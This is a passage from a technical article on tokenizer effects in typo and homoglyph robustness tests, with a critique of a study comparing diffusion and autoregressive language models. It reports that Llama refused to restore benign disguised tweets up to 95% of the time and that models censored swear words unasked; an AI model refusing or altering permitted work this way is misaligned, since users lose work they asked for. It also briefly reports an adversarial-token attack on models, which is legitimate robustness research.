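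Newer models still have faulty tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) use a broader definition, calling a token faulty if the model can't repeat it, spell it or count its characters. They found that 12% to 20% of the vocabulary was faulty in each of ten models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. Counting characters is hard for models in general, but less than a third of the faulty tokens failed only that test.

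Most under-trained tokens are long, odd strings that a typo is unlikely to create, but a missing space can create one. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model correctly described a library of icons when asked about "fort awesome", but described a game about building forts when asked about "fortawesome", a single faulty token.

Homoglyphs carry more risk because they use rare characters. In the Mistral models that Land and Bartolo tested, a letter from the Limbu script of Nepal and India was among the most under-trained tokens. Gemma had many under-trained tokens containing the long s (ſ), which Unicode's confusables file lists as a look-alike for f. Land and Bartolo's counts also leave out tokens that hold only part of a character, because these can't be written in a prompt on their own. Rare look-alikes often produce such tokens, so the published counts may understate the problem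 for a homoglyph test.

### Other ways to exaggerate a drop

A vocabulary may lack the substituted character. For example, the tokenizer of T5, a Google model from 2020, can't represent curly braces, and Altıntaş and colleagues note that this makes it poorly suited to many programming languages. The damage is greatest when the tokenizer replaces the whole word with an unknown token, because the model loses the other letters too.

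A byte-based tokenizer preserves the character but may split it into several tokens. The evaluator needs to know whether that one letter has its own token, and token counts for a whole language are a poor guide to this. Li and colleagues report that Ukrainian text took 43% fewer tokens with Gemma's tokenizer than with Pythia's, but much of the saving could come from tokens for whole Ukrainian words, which don't help with a lone Cyrillic а inside "Canada".

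*TokEval* (Meister, 2026), a set of tests for tokenizers, includes a suitable measure, the character split rate, which is the share of multi-byte characters whose bytes fall into more than one token. It is calculated separately for characters of two, three and four bytes. When calculated only on the look-alikes in a test, it shows how often the substituted character is itself split between tokens.

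Adding tokens for rare scripts lowers this rate but can cause another problem. Meister trained models with many tokenizers, including one that treated languages unusually equally. The model with that tokenizer was one of the worst at predicting text among models whose tokenizers used a similar algorithm and the same mix of languages. Meister suggests, but did not test, that the extra tokens for small languages appeared too rarely in training for the model to learn them. If so, giving a rare look-alike its own token could replace several well-learned bytes with a token the model barely learned.

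The extra tokens can also push a prompt past the input limit. If a prompt of 3,600 tokens grows by 20%, it reaches 4,320, and software with a limit of 4,096 cuts off 224 tokens.

Line endings can distort the measured drop and are easy to miss. Windows programs often end each line with a carriage return and a line feed, while other systems use only a line feed. Land and Bartolo found that GPT-2's token for the carriage return appears untrained. If the program that inserts the typos also saves the file with Windows line endings, a GPT-2 model may receive an unfamiliar token on every line of the edited text that never appears in the clean text.

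### What can hide a drop

Some tokenizers undo the edit before the model receives the text, as XGLM's does with most styled letters. This protects the model's users from the effects of the edit, but it isn't evidence that the model can read styled letters. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that such a tokenizer also can't faithfully represent or produce the styled text that people write.

Lowercasing hides capitalization errors, such as "cANADA", but it doesn't reliably hide homoglyphs. "paypaI", with a capital I in place of the l, becomes "paypai", an ordinary misspelling. The Greek capital Α becomes α, which no longer looks like a Latin letter. Accent stripping removes the accented substitutes common in phishing messages, but it also turns the Russian й into и, a different letter.

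A common misspelling such as "teh" may have its own well-trained token. A test built from frequent misspellings will then show a smaller drop than one that swaps in random neighbouring keys. That result is useful if real users make those mistakes, but it doesn't mean the model can decipher new ones. The evaluator can count how many edited words remain a single token and read through them. Some will be familiar misspellings, some other real words, and a few may be faulty tokens like "fortawesome".

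Faulty tokens in the clean question can hide a drop. Tang and colleagues gave five models tasks containing such tokens, including exact copying and questions about names. The models' average accuracy was 45.2%, and it rose to 67.8% when the researchers split the same text into better tokens. A typo in one of these words might also happen to produce better tokens, which would offset some of the harm typos do elsewhere. Such words are probably too rare in most benchmarks to change the average much, but they could matter in a test full of product names or computer code.

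A company that hosts a model may clean up the text before the model receives it, for instance by removing invisible characters or replacing known look-alikes. It could also change how words are split. GlitchPatch, which is meant for this kind of use, replaces the IDs of known faulty tokens without changing the text, the tokenizer or the model. If a company used it, the model would receive different tokens from those the published tokenizer produces.

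An outsider can look for cleanup by comparing the input token counts the service reports for the clean and edited prompts. If hundreds of Cyrillic substitutions don't change the count, something probably removed them. Asking the model to repeat the text gives weaker evidence, because the model may return a Latin "a" even if it received a Cyrillic one.

Repetition tests are more useful for identifying a hidden tokenizer. Land and Bartolo asked commercial models to repeat strings that are under-trained in known vocabularies. Mistral's "medium" model failed on strings typical of Llama 2, which supported reports that its developers had built it from a Llama 2 model.

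### Using the wrong tokenizer in the test

Evaluators can also borrow a tokenizer by mistake, when they choose edits or count tokens with one that the tested model doesn't use. For example, the typo "doctro" has a token-edit distance of 2 from "doctor" with GPT-4o's tokenizer and 3 with Llama 3.2's. An evaluator who measured Llama's inputs with GPT-4o's tokenizer would underestimate how much the typo changes the tokens, and might wrongly conclude that the model copes badly with small changes.

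An evaluator who keeps only the typos that break the most GPT-4o tokens biases the test against GPT-4o. This tests GPT-4o on its own worst cases but Llama on something closer to a random selection. Choosing which characters to edit at random avoids this bias.

Even the right tokenizer can produce the wrong tokens in a different software version. Land and Bartolo found more than 200 tokens for combinations of spaces and line breaks that OLMo's tokenizer could no longer produce, although many had apparently appeared in the model's training. They traced this partly to a change in the software library. Yi's developers advised against using the "fast" version of that model's tokenizer. A robustness report should therefore name the library version and tokenizer settings as well as the model.

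### Finding the cause of a suspicious result

The following checks start with the cheapest. The first two don't involve running the model at all.

1. Read the tokenizer file that comes with the model. Note any normalization, lowercasing or accent stripping, what happens to missing characters, and which look-alikes have their own entries. TokEval automates sixteen checks of this kind, including whether the vocabulary covers all bytes. They are worth running even on a new tokenizer, since Meister discovered that one of the study's own tokenizers lacked some bytes only after training a model with it.
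2. Encode a sample of edited questions, decode the tokens back into text, and compare the result with both the edited and the clean versions.
3. Calculate the token-edit distance and the change in length with the tested model's own tokenizer. Count the unknown tokens. If the model's weights are public, check whether the new tokens have unusually small embeddings.
4. Convert the look-alikes back to Latin letters and test the model again, one group of characters at a time.
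5. Test the clean text with altered segmentation, using splits as close as possible to those in the edited text.

A low error rate in the decoding check can be misleading in a homoglyph test. Meister recommends measuring how often the decoded text matches the original exactly, along with the character error rate, which is the number of character edits needed to restore the original divided by the text's length. If many texts fail to match but the error rate is close to zero, the usual explanation is a minor change such as normalization. In a homoglyph test, that change may be the entire edit. If the tokenizer undoes the only substitution in a 30-character question, the error rate is only about 3%, but the model receives the clean question.

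The evaluator can restore only the look-alikes without their own tokens, then restore the same number of those that have one. If the first change recovers much more accuracy, the characters without their own tokens probably cause most of the harm. Restoring every look-alike at once reveals little about the cause because it reproduces the clean file, and the score should return to its clean value. If it doesn't, the software has changed something else.

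Splitting a word into different tokens can show whether the original token is at fault, because the letters stay the same. Tang and colleagues repaired 85% of faulty tokens on average by finding a better split for each. But trying a single alternative isn't enough to rule out a fault in the token. When they applied one fixed rule, splitting every faulty token into characters or bytes, they repaired only about half in the three models they tried, even with no limit on length.

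The safest method is to change the token IDs only for the word under test and leave the tokenizer file alone. When Tang and colleagues deleted the merges that produce faulty tokens, they repaired about 40% of those tokens but broke 6% to 10% of the normal ones. In Qwen3.8, deleting the merge for the faulty token "rastructure" also split the normal token "Infrastructure" into three, and the model then failed on it.

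The table lists the main outcomes.

| Result | What it implies |
|---|---|
| The edited text decodes to the clean question | The tokenizer undid the edit, so a drop of zero is no evidence that the model can read it. |
| Edited words become unknown tokens | The tokenizer discarded the spelling. The model can use only the context. |
| The new tokens have very small embeddings | The model has barely trained on them. More training might reduce the drop without a new tokenizer. |
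| Restoring look-alikes without their own tokens recovers most of the loss | The vocabulary covers those characters poorly. More common look-alikes would probably do less harm. |
| Clean text loses as much when split in the same places | Fragmentation is enough to explain the drop. |
| Clean text loses little when split in the same places | The unfamiliar character or the wrong letter causes most of the drop. |
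| Clean text improves when split differently | The usual tokens are poorly trained, so the clean score is too low and may hide part of the drop. |

Several causes can apply at once. A look-alike character can break up a word, lack its own token and produce bytes that the model has rarely seen in that order. The checks then show which repair would help most, but not exactly how much each cause contributes to the drop.

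### Restoring disguised text

In practice, nobody has a list of the edits in a scammer's message, so a repair has to work without one. Cooper and colleagues tested whether language models could make such repairs. They collected 2,433 disguised spellings from real offensive tweets, inserted them into a separate set of ordinary and hateful tweets, and asked GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B to restore the text in two ways. In the direct method, the model replaced the non-Latin characters itself. In the indirect method, a program first replaced every non-Latin character with an underscore, and the model filled in the blanks.

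The table compares these methods with Unidecode, a program that converts text to plain Latin letters by fixed rules. A similarity of 1 means a perfect match. The artificial set had 28,746 tweets, and the real set had 700, which people restored by hand for comparison.

| Method | Similarity, artificial set | Similarity, real tweets | Character edits still needed per real tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 0.64 | 0.53 | 10.7 |
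| Unidecode | 0.78 | 0.69 | 7.0 |
| Llama, indirect | 0.81 | 0.57 | 13.0 |
| Llama, direct | 0.89 | 0.65 | 10.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, indirect | 0.91 | 0.75 | 7.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, direct | 0.96 | 0.89 | 3.4 |

GPT-4o mini did best with the direct method, but every method did worse on real tweets than on artificial ones. Llama's indirect method left real tweets further from the correct text than they were before. Unidecode's weakness is that it converts letters by sound, so it turns the Cyrillic р, which looks like p, into r. NFC and NFKD, a relative of NFKC, had almost no effect, as expected for Cyrillic letters.

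Restoration also helped older models detect hate speech. Cooper and colleagues used F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Across four detectors, the average F1 was 0.40 on the disguised tweets, 0.65 after GPT-4o mini restored them directly, and 0.66 after people restored them. The gain is probably real, but some other published scores look wrong. NFC barely changes these tweets, yet one detector's published F1 falls from 0.52 to 0.04 when it is applied.

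The models also made errors that a robustness test would need to catch. In a sample of 200 real tweets, the indirect method left underscores in 15 of GPT-4o mini's outputs and 20 of Llama's, mostly in hashtags. Both models sometimes censored swear words without being asked to. Llama often refused to restore the text, depending on the examples in its prompt, and with one set it refused for 95% of the tweets.

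An evaluator who uses a language model to restore the text as a control should therefore run it on the clean questions too. The model might correct typos, reword a sentence or change a number, and any of these could alter the score for reasons unrelated to homoglyphs. If accuracy on the clean questions falls after "restoration", the model's edits are lowering it, and the score on restored homoglyphs will understate how much accuracy a more careful repair could recover.

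Genuine multilingual text is harder to handle because both methods treat every non-Latin character as something to replace. In the sentence "My friend Иван lives in Canada", the indirect method would blank out the whole name and have the model guess it. The direct method might turn it into "Ivan", which is readable but no longer what the writer typed. Cooper and colleagues measured only how well the models recovered Latin text, so it is unknown how often such errors occur.

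A more cautious program could restore only words that mix alphabets. It would leave "Иван" unchanged and still repair "Cаnada", but it would miss words written entirely in look-alikes. These made up 172 of the 2,433 spellings from real tweets, or about 7%.

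## A worked case: diffusion models and the tokenizer they were said to borrow

In July 2026, Yadav and colleagues compared diffusion language models with ordinary ones on misspelled and otherwise damaged questions. They warned that Llama 3's tokenizer might have exaggerated LLaDA's drop on homoglyphs. But LLaDA's developers describe a different tokenizer, and the study's table shows that homoglyphs lowered LLaDA's performance less than any other character edit did.

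### How a diffusion model handles a damaged prompt

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning they write from left to right, predicting each token from the ones before it. LLaDA instead starts with masked positions where the answer will go. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and masks the rest again. In this study it took 128 steps and generated the answer in blocks of 32 tokens.

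The diffusion model never masks the question, so a typo stays in the prompt through every step. But the model might recognise the damaged word more easily than an autoregressive model would, because it can use the words on both sides, while an autoregressive model processing that word can use only the words before it.

### The two pairs

Yadav and colleagues paired two diffusion models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B respectively. All four were instruction-tuned. They tested them on TriviaQA (trivia questions with open answers), GSM8K (maths problems) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions).

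The 32 noise conditions were five types of character edit, each at rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, and four types of word edit, each at 10%, 20% and 30%. The character edits were keyboard typos, homoglyphs, and random transpositions, deletions and insertions. The word edits deleted words, shuffled neighbouring words, repeated words or replaced them with synonyms. Each condition used 200 questions, and the edits could fall anywhere in the prompt, including the instructions.

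Each cell of the table lists the diffusion model first. The last column gives the share of conditions in which the diffusion model had the smaller relative drop.

| Task | Pair | Clean accuracy | Average accuracy with edits | Average relative drop | Diffusion model ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | LLaDA / Llama 3 | 18.5% / 54.5% | 12.8% / 32.3% | 31.9% / 40.8% | 88% |
| GSM8K | LLaDA / Llama 3 | 62.5% / 46.0% | 43.4% / 24.5% | 30.6% / 47.0% | 91% |
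| ARC-Challenge | LLaDA / Llama 3 | 86.0% / 84.0% | 64.3% / 54.2% | 25.2% / 35.4% | 88% |
| TriviaQA | Dream / Qwen2.5 | 22.0% / 40.0% | 14.4% / 26.7% | 34.5% / 33.3% | 41% |
| GSM8K | Dream / Qwen2.5 | 19.0% / 82.5% | 12.1% / 56.8% | 37.4% / 31.5% | 34% |
| ARC-Challenge | Dream / Qwen2.5 | 81.5% / 90.0% | 64.9% / 72.0% | 20.4% / 20.0% | 47% |

LLaDA kept more of its accuracy than Llama 3 on every task, but Dream had no such advantage over Qwen2.5. The researchers conclude that robustness to ordinary noise depends on how each model was trained, and that diffusion doesn't guarantee it.

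LLaDA's lead on TriviaQA has little practical value, since Llama 3 still answered two and a half times as many of the edited questions correctly. On the other two tasks, LLaDA was ahead on both measures. Its lead on ARC-Challenge also remains after correcting for guessing. LLaDA lost 36% of its margin above the 25% chance score, while Llama 3 lost about half.

### Some of the clean scores are too low

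The GSM8K results need more caution, because three of the four models did far worse on clean problems than their published scores. Yadav and colleagues measured 62.5% for LLaDA and 46.0% for Llama 3, while *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 78.6% and 78.3%. They measured 19.0% for Dream, while *Dream 7B* (Ye, Xie and colleagues, 2025) reports 81.0%. With 200 questions, sampling error is only about seven points either way, which is too small to explain these gaps.

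Part of the gap may come from the prompts. Nie and colleagues put four solved examples before each problem, and Yadav and colleagues used none. But Liu and colleagues got 76.9% from the same Llama 3 model in their typo test, so the model's ability probably doesn't explain the 46.0%. The prompt asked for the final answer after four hash signs, and a grader that looks only there would reject correct answers written in another form.

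Dream's score is less than a quarter of the published one. The study notes that Dream's default software setting, which fills in tokens in random order, cuts accuracy on long answers by a factor of three to four. It reports using the recommended setting instead, so the cause is unclear, but the shortfall is about the size that the wrong setting would produce. Dream's GSM8K result, the only one in which it did significantly worse than Qwen2.5, therefore deserves little weight.

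### Editing only the question

Damaged instructions could have caused some of the drops, so the researchers repeated part of the test, editing only the question. They used transpositions, homoglyphs and word deletion at a rate of 20%, with 100 questions for the LLaDA pair and 50 for the Dream pair. The table shows the average relative drops, again with the diffusion model first.

| Task | LLaDA / Llama 3 | Dream / Qwen2.5 |
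|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 27.5% / 51.2% | 22.2% / 33.3% |
| GSM8K | 48.8% / 52.7% | 38.3% / 46.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 10.0% / 18.1% | 5.2% / 5.3% |

LLaDA's average lead was 11.9 points and Dream's was 6.3. Yadav and colleagues take this as confirmation of the main result, in which LLaDA had an advantage and Dream didn't. The confirmation is weak because Dream went from slightly behind on all three tasks to slightly ahead, and with a clean score near 19%, it would have had only about ten correct GSM8K answers that could become wrong.

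LLaDA's lead on GSM8K shrank to 3.9 points. When the same three edits could fall anywhere in the prompt, its lead averaged about 21 points across all the rates. Much of LLaDA's advantage in maths may therefore come from coping better with damaged instructions. That would fit Llama 3's oddly low score on clean prompts, if Llama 3 was already struggling with the answer format.

### The homoglyph result

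An appendix to the study describes homoglyphs as consistently the most damaging character edit for diffusion models, but not for autoregressive ones. The results in the appendix's table differ from this description. The table gives the area under the relative-drop curve for each character edit, where a higher number means more harm.

| Edit | LLaDA, GSM8K | Llama 3, GSM8K | LLaDA, TriviaQA | Llama 3, TriviaQA |
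|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | 0.129 | 0.389 | 0.441 | 0.573 |
| Keyboard typo | 0.266 | 0.537 | 0.454 | 0.647 |
| Insertion | 0.348 | 0.551 | 0.470 | 0.584 |
| Transposition | 0.525 | 0.701 | 0.641 | 0.645 |
| Deletion | 0.580 | 0.749 | 0.551 | 0.635 |

Homoglyphs have the lowest number in every column. For LLaDA, the most damaging edit was transposition on TriviaQA and deletion on GSM8K. The appendix also says that word edits disproportionately damage diffusion models, but LLaDA had a smaller area than Llama 3 for all four word edits on both tasks. The appendix may be describing earlier results, since the researchers mention correcting Dream's settings during the project.

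Most of these areas are too large to be the plain sums that the study's formula describes. They are probably average drops (areas divided by the range of rates). LLaDA's nine GSM8K areas, including those for word edits, average 0.32 when weighted by the number of rates tested, close to its average relative drop of 0.31 on that task. The other three columns match about as well. Rescaling all the areas in this way doesn't change their order, so they still don't support the claim about homoglyphs.

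The low numbers don't prove that a homoglyph does less harm than a typo, because the study reports only nominal rates and the homoglyph test probably changed fewer characters. Another likely reason in maths problems is that transposing, deleting or inserting characters can change a number and with it the correct answer, and the study doesn't mention protecting digits. Swapping in a Cyrillic letter leaves the numbers unchanged, which could explain why homoglyphs stand out more on GSM8K than on TriviaQA.

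### Which tokenizer LLaDA uses

Nie and colleagues, who developed LLaDA, list 126,464 vocabulary entries for it and 128,000 for Llama 3. They write that the sizes differ because they used a tokenizer adapted to their own data. They cite the GPT-3 paper, not Llama, for the type of tokenizer.

The published files are consistent with this account. A configuration for a smaller LLaDA model on Hugging Face also has a vocabulary of 126,464 entries, and it places the mask and end-of-text tokens at ID numbers just above 126,000, where Llama 3 has ordinary tokens. The tokenizer file in GSAI-ML's *LLaDA-8B-Instruct*, the official release, is 6.1 MB, while the copy of Llama 3's in NousResearch's *Meta-Llama-3-8B* is 9.09 MB. File sizes are weaker evidence than the developers' own description, because software can save the same vocabulary in files of different sizes.

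LLaDA's tokenizer may still have been borrowed from an earlier model. Nie and colleagues compared LLaDA with a 7-billion-parameter autoregressive model that they had trained earlier and that has the same vocabulary size. If the two share a tokenizer, as seems likely, it had already been used in a model that writes from left to right. Several of LLaDA's developers worked at Ant Group, and the tokenizer file in inclusionAI's *Ling-lite-base*, an Ant Group model, is 6.1 MB, like LLaDA's, though that may be a coincidence. Yadav and colleagues could therefore be right that nobody designed LLaDA's tokenizer for masked prediction, even though they named the wrong source.

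Dream is the model that almost certainly does borrow its tokenizer from Qwen2.5, perhaps with an extra token or two for masking. Ye and colleagues gave it the same configuration as Qwen2.5-7B and started its training from Qwen2.5's weights. Those weights include an embedding for each of Qwen2.5's tokens, and the embeddings would be useless if the token IDs stood for different pieces of text in Dream.

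### Do these tokenizers convert look-alikes to Latin letters?

Yadav and colleagues give two explanations that can't both be true of the same tokenizer. In the main text, they say autoregressive models handle homoglyphs best because modern tokenizers automatically map look-alikes to their Latin equivalents. In the appendix, they suggest that LLaDA's tokenizer, which they believe came from Llama 3, turns the same characters into rare or out-of-vocabulary tokens.

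The study's results rule out the first explanation for Llama 3. If its tokenizer had restored the Latin letters, Llama 3 would have received the clean question and lost no accuracy. But it lost roughly 57% of its accuracy on TriviaQA and 39% on GSM8K, if the areas are average drops.

The available evidence about the tokenizers supports the same conclusion. PyTorch's *Llama3Tokenizer* documentation describes Llama 3's as a tiktoken tokenizer, so it uses OpenAI's library for byte-level BPE. That library doesn't normalize text, and Altıntaş and colleagues list the tokenizer of the later Llama 3.2 as applying no Unicode normalization. A test in the Transformers library, mirrored on GitLink, checks that the Qwen2 tokenizer applies NFC, which doesn't affect Cyrillic look-alikes, and nothing stronger. Qwen2.5 uses the same tokenizer code.

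"Out-of-vocabulary" is also wrong for byte-level tokenizers, which can represent any character. *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026) examined three recent tokenizers, including Qwen3.8's, and found all 256 single bytes in each. LLaDA's tokenizer probably works the same way, since GPT-3's did. A look-alike could easily become a rare token or a pair of bytes in LLaDA, but the study doesn't show which tokens its prompts produced.

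### What the models can detect

Yadav and colleagues also tested whether the edits could be detected inside the models. They recorded each token's internal state at 17 layers, using 100 sequences per condition, and trained a simple classifier to tell damaged tokens from clean ones. At the best layer, its accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 98.6%. For homoglyphs in TriviaQA, it was 97.1% on LLaDA, 94.6% on Llama 3, 94.4% on Dream and 95.3% on Qwen2.5. This is further evidence that the tokenizers don't remove look-alikes, since the classifier couldn't detect them if they had been removed before reaching the model.

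The researchers also argue that since all four models register the damage, the failure must come later, when the model writes its answer. In the abstract they place the fault entirely there, although in the main text they call the evidence correlational and only consistent with that explanation. The weaker claim is the right one, because a Cyrillic letter produces unusual tokens and a classifier may succeed just by recognising them. The model could register that something is odd about "Cаnada" without identifying the word as Canada.

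A second experiment doesn't settle the matter either. Yadav and colleagues tried to repair the prompt before LLaDA answered, by masking suspicious tokens and letting the model fill them in. With keyboard typos in 15% of the characters, LLaDA solved 49.5% of the GSM8K problems without repair. The best repair raised this to 50.0%, and one that used a spell-checker lowered it to 42.5%, partly because the spell-checker flagged valid names and mathematical terms. They see this as evidence of a fault in the writing stage. But a perfect repair would restore the clean prompt, on which LLaDA scored 62.5%. The experiment shows that these repairs were poor, but gives little evidence of how much a good one would help.

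### What the tokenizer can explain

Dream and Qwen2.5 receive the same tokens for the same edited prompt, so the tokenizer can't by itself make one lose more than the other. It could still matter if training taught the two models different things about the same rare fragment, but any such effect was too small to give Dream a clear lead or deficit on TriviaQA or ARC-Challenge. The lack of a clear difference is the study's most useful result and, even with the weaknesses in the GSM8K scores, is good evidence that diffusion training doesn't reliably make a model more robust.

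The LLaDA comparison is harder to interpret because LLaDA and Llama 3 receive different tokens and also differ in many other ways. LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Only Llama 3's developers used reinforcement learning after instruction tuning. LLaDA held up better on these prompts, but any of these differences could be the reason, so the study can't show that diffusion caused LLaDA's lead.

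The original warning also got the direction of the bias wrong. An unsuitable tokenizer would exaggerate LLaDA's homoglyph drop, which was already smaller than Llama 3's, so correcting for it would only widen LLaDA's lead. A more worrying possibility is that LLaDA's tokenizer may split the edited words in a more helpful way, making diffusion look better than it is. A simple first check would be to run the saved prompts through both tokenizers and compare how much the edits disrupt the tokens.

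The study's other main findings have less to do with tokenizers. Both diffusion models were overconfident. LLaDA's average confidence on clean TriviaQA questions was 99.9%, but it got only 18.5% of them right. Llama 3's average confidence was 83.7%, and it got 54.5% right. The diffusion models remained less well calibrated on average under most of the other definitions of confidence the researchers tried. Both also resisted an attack that adds up to eight specially chosen tokens to the prompt. The attack lowered scores by up to 44 points for Llama 3, 25 for Qwen2.5, 5 for Dream and 0 for LLaDA. That test used only 50 questions and a short search, and the researchers don't claim that the diffusion models would resist stronger attacks.

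Two models trained by Nie and colleagues may allow a better comparison for homoglyphs. One is a diffusion model and the other is autoregressive, but both have about 1.5 billion parameters and share the same architecture, data and vocabulary. If both answered the same edited questions, any difference in their results would have to come from how they learned and read text, or from chance. Models this small are weak at maths, so the questions would need to be easy. Comparing the 7-billion-parameter autoregressive model with LLaDA-8B could then check the result at larger scale, since the two share data and vocabulary size, though the autoregressive model has fewer layers.
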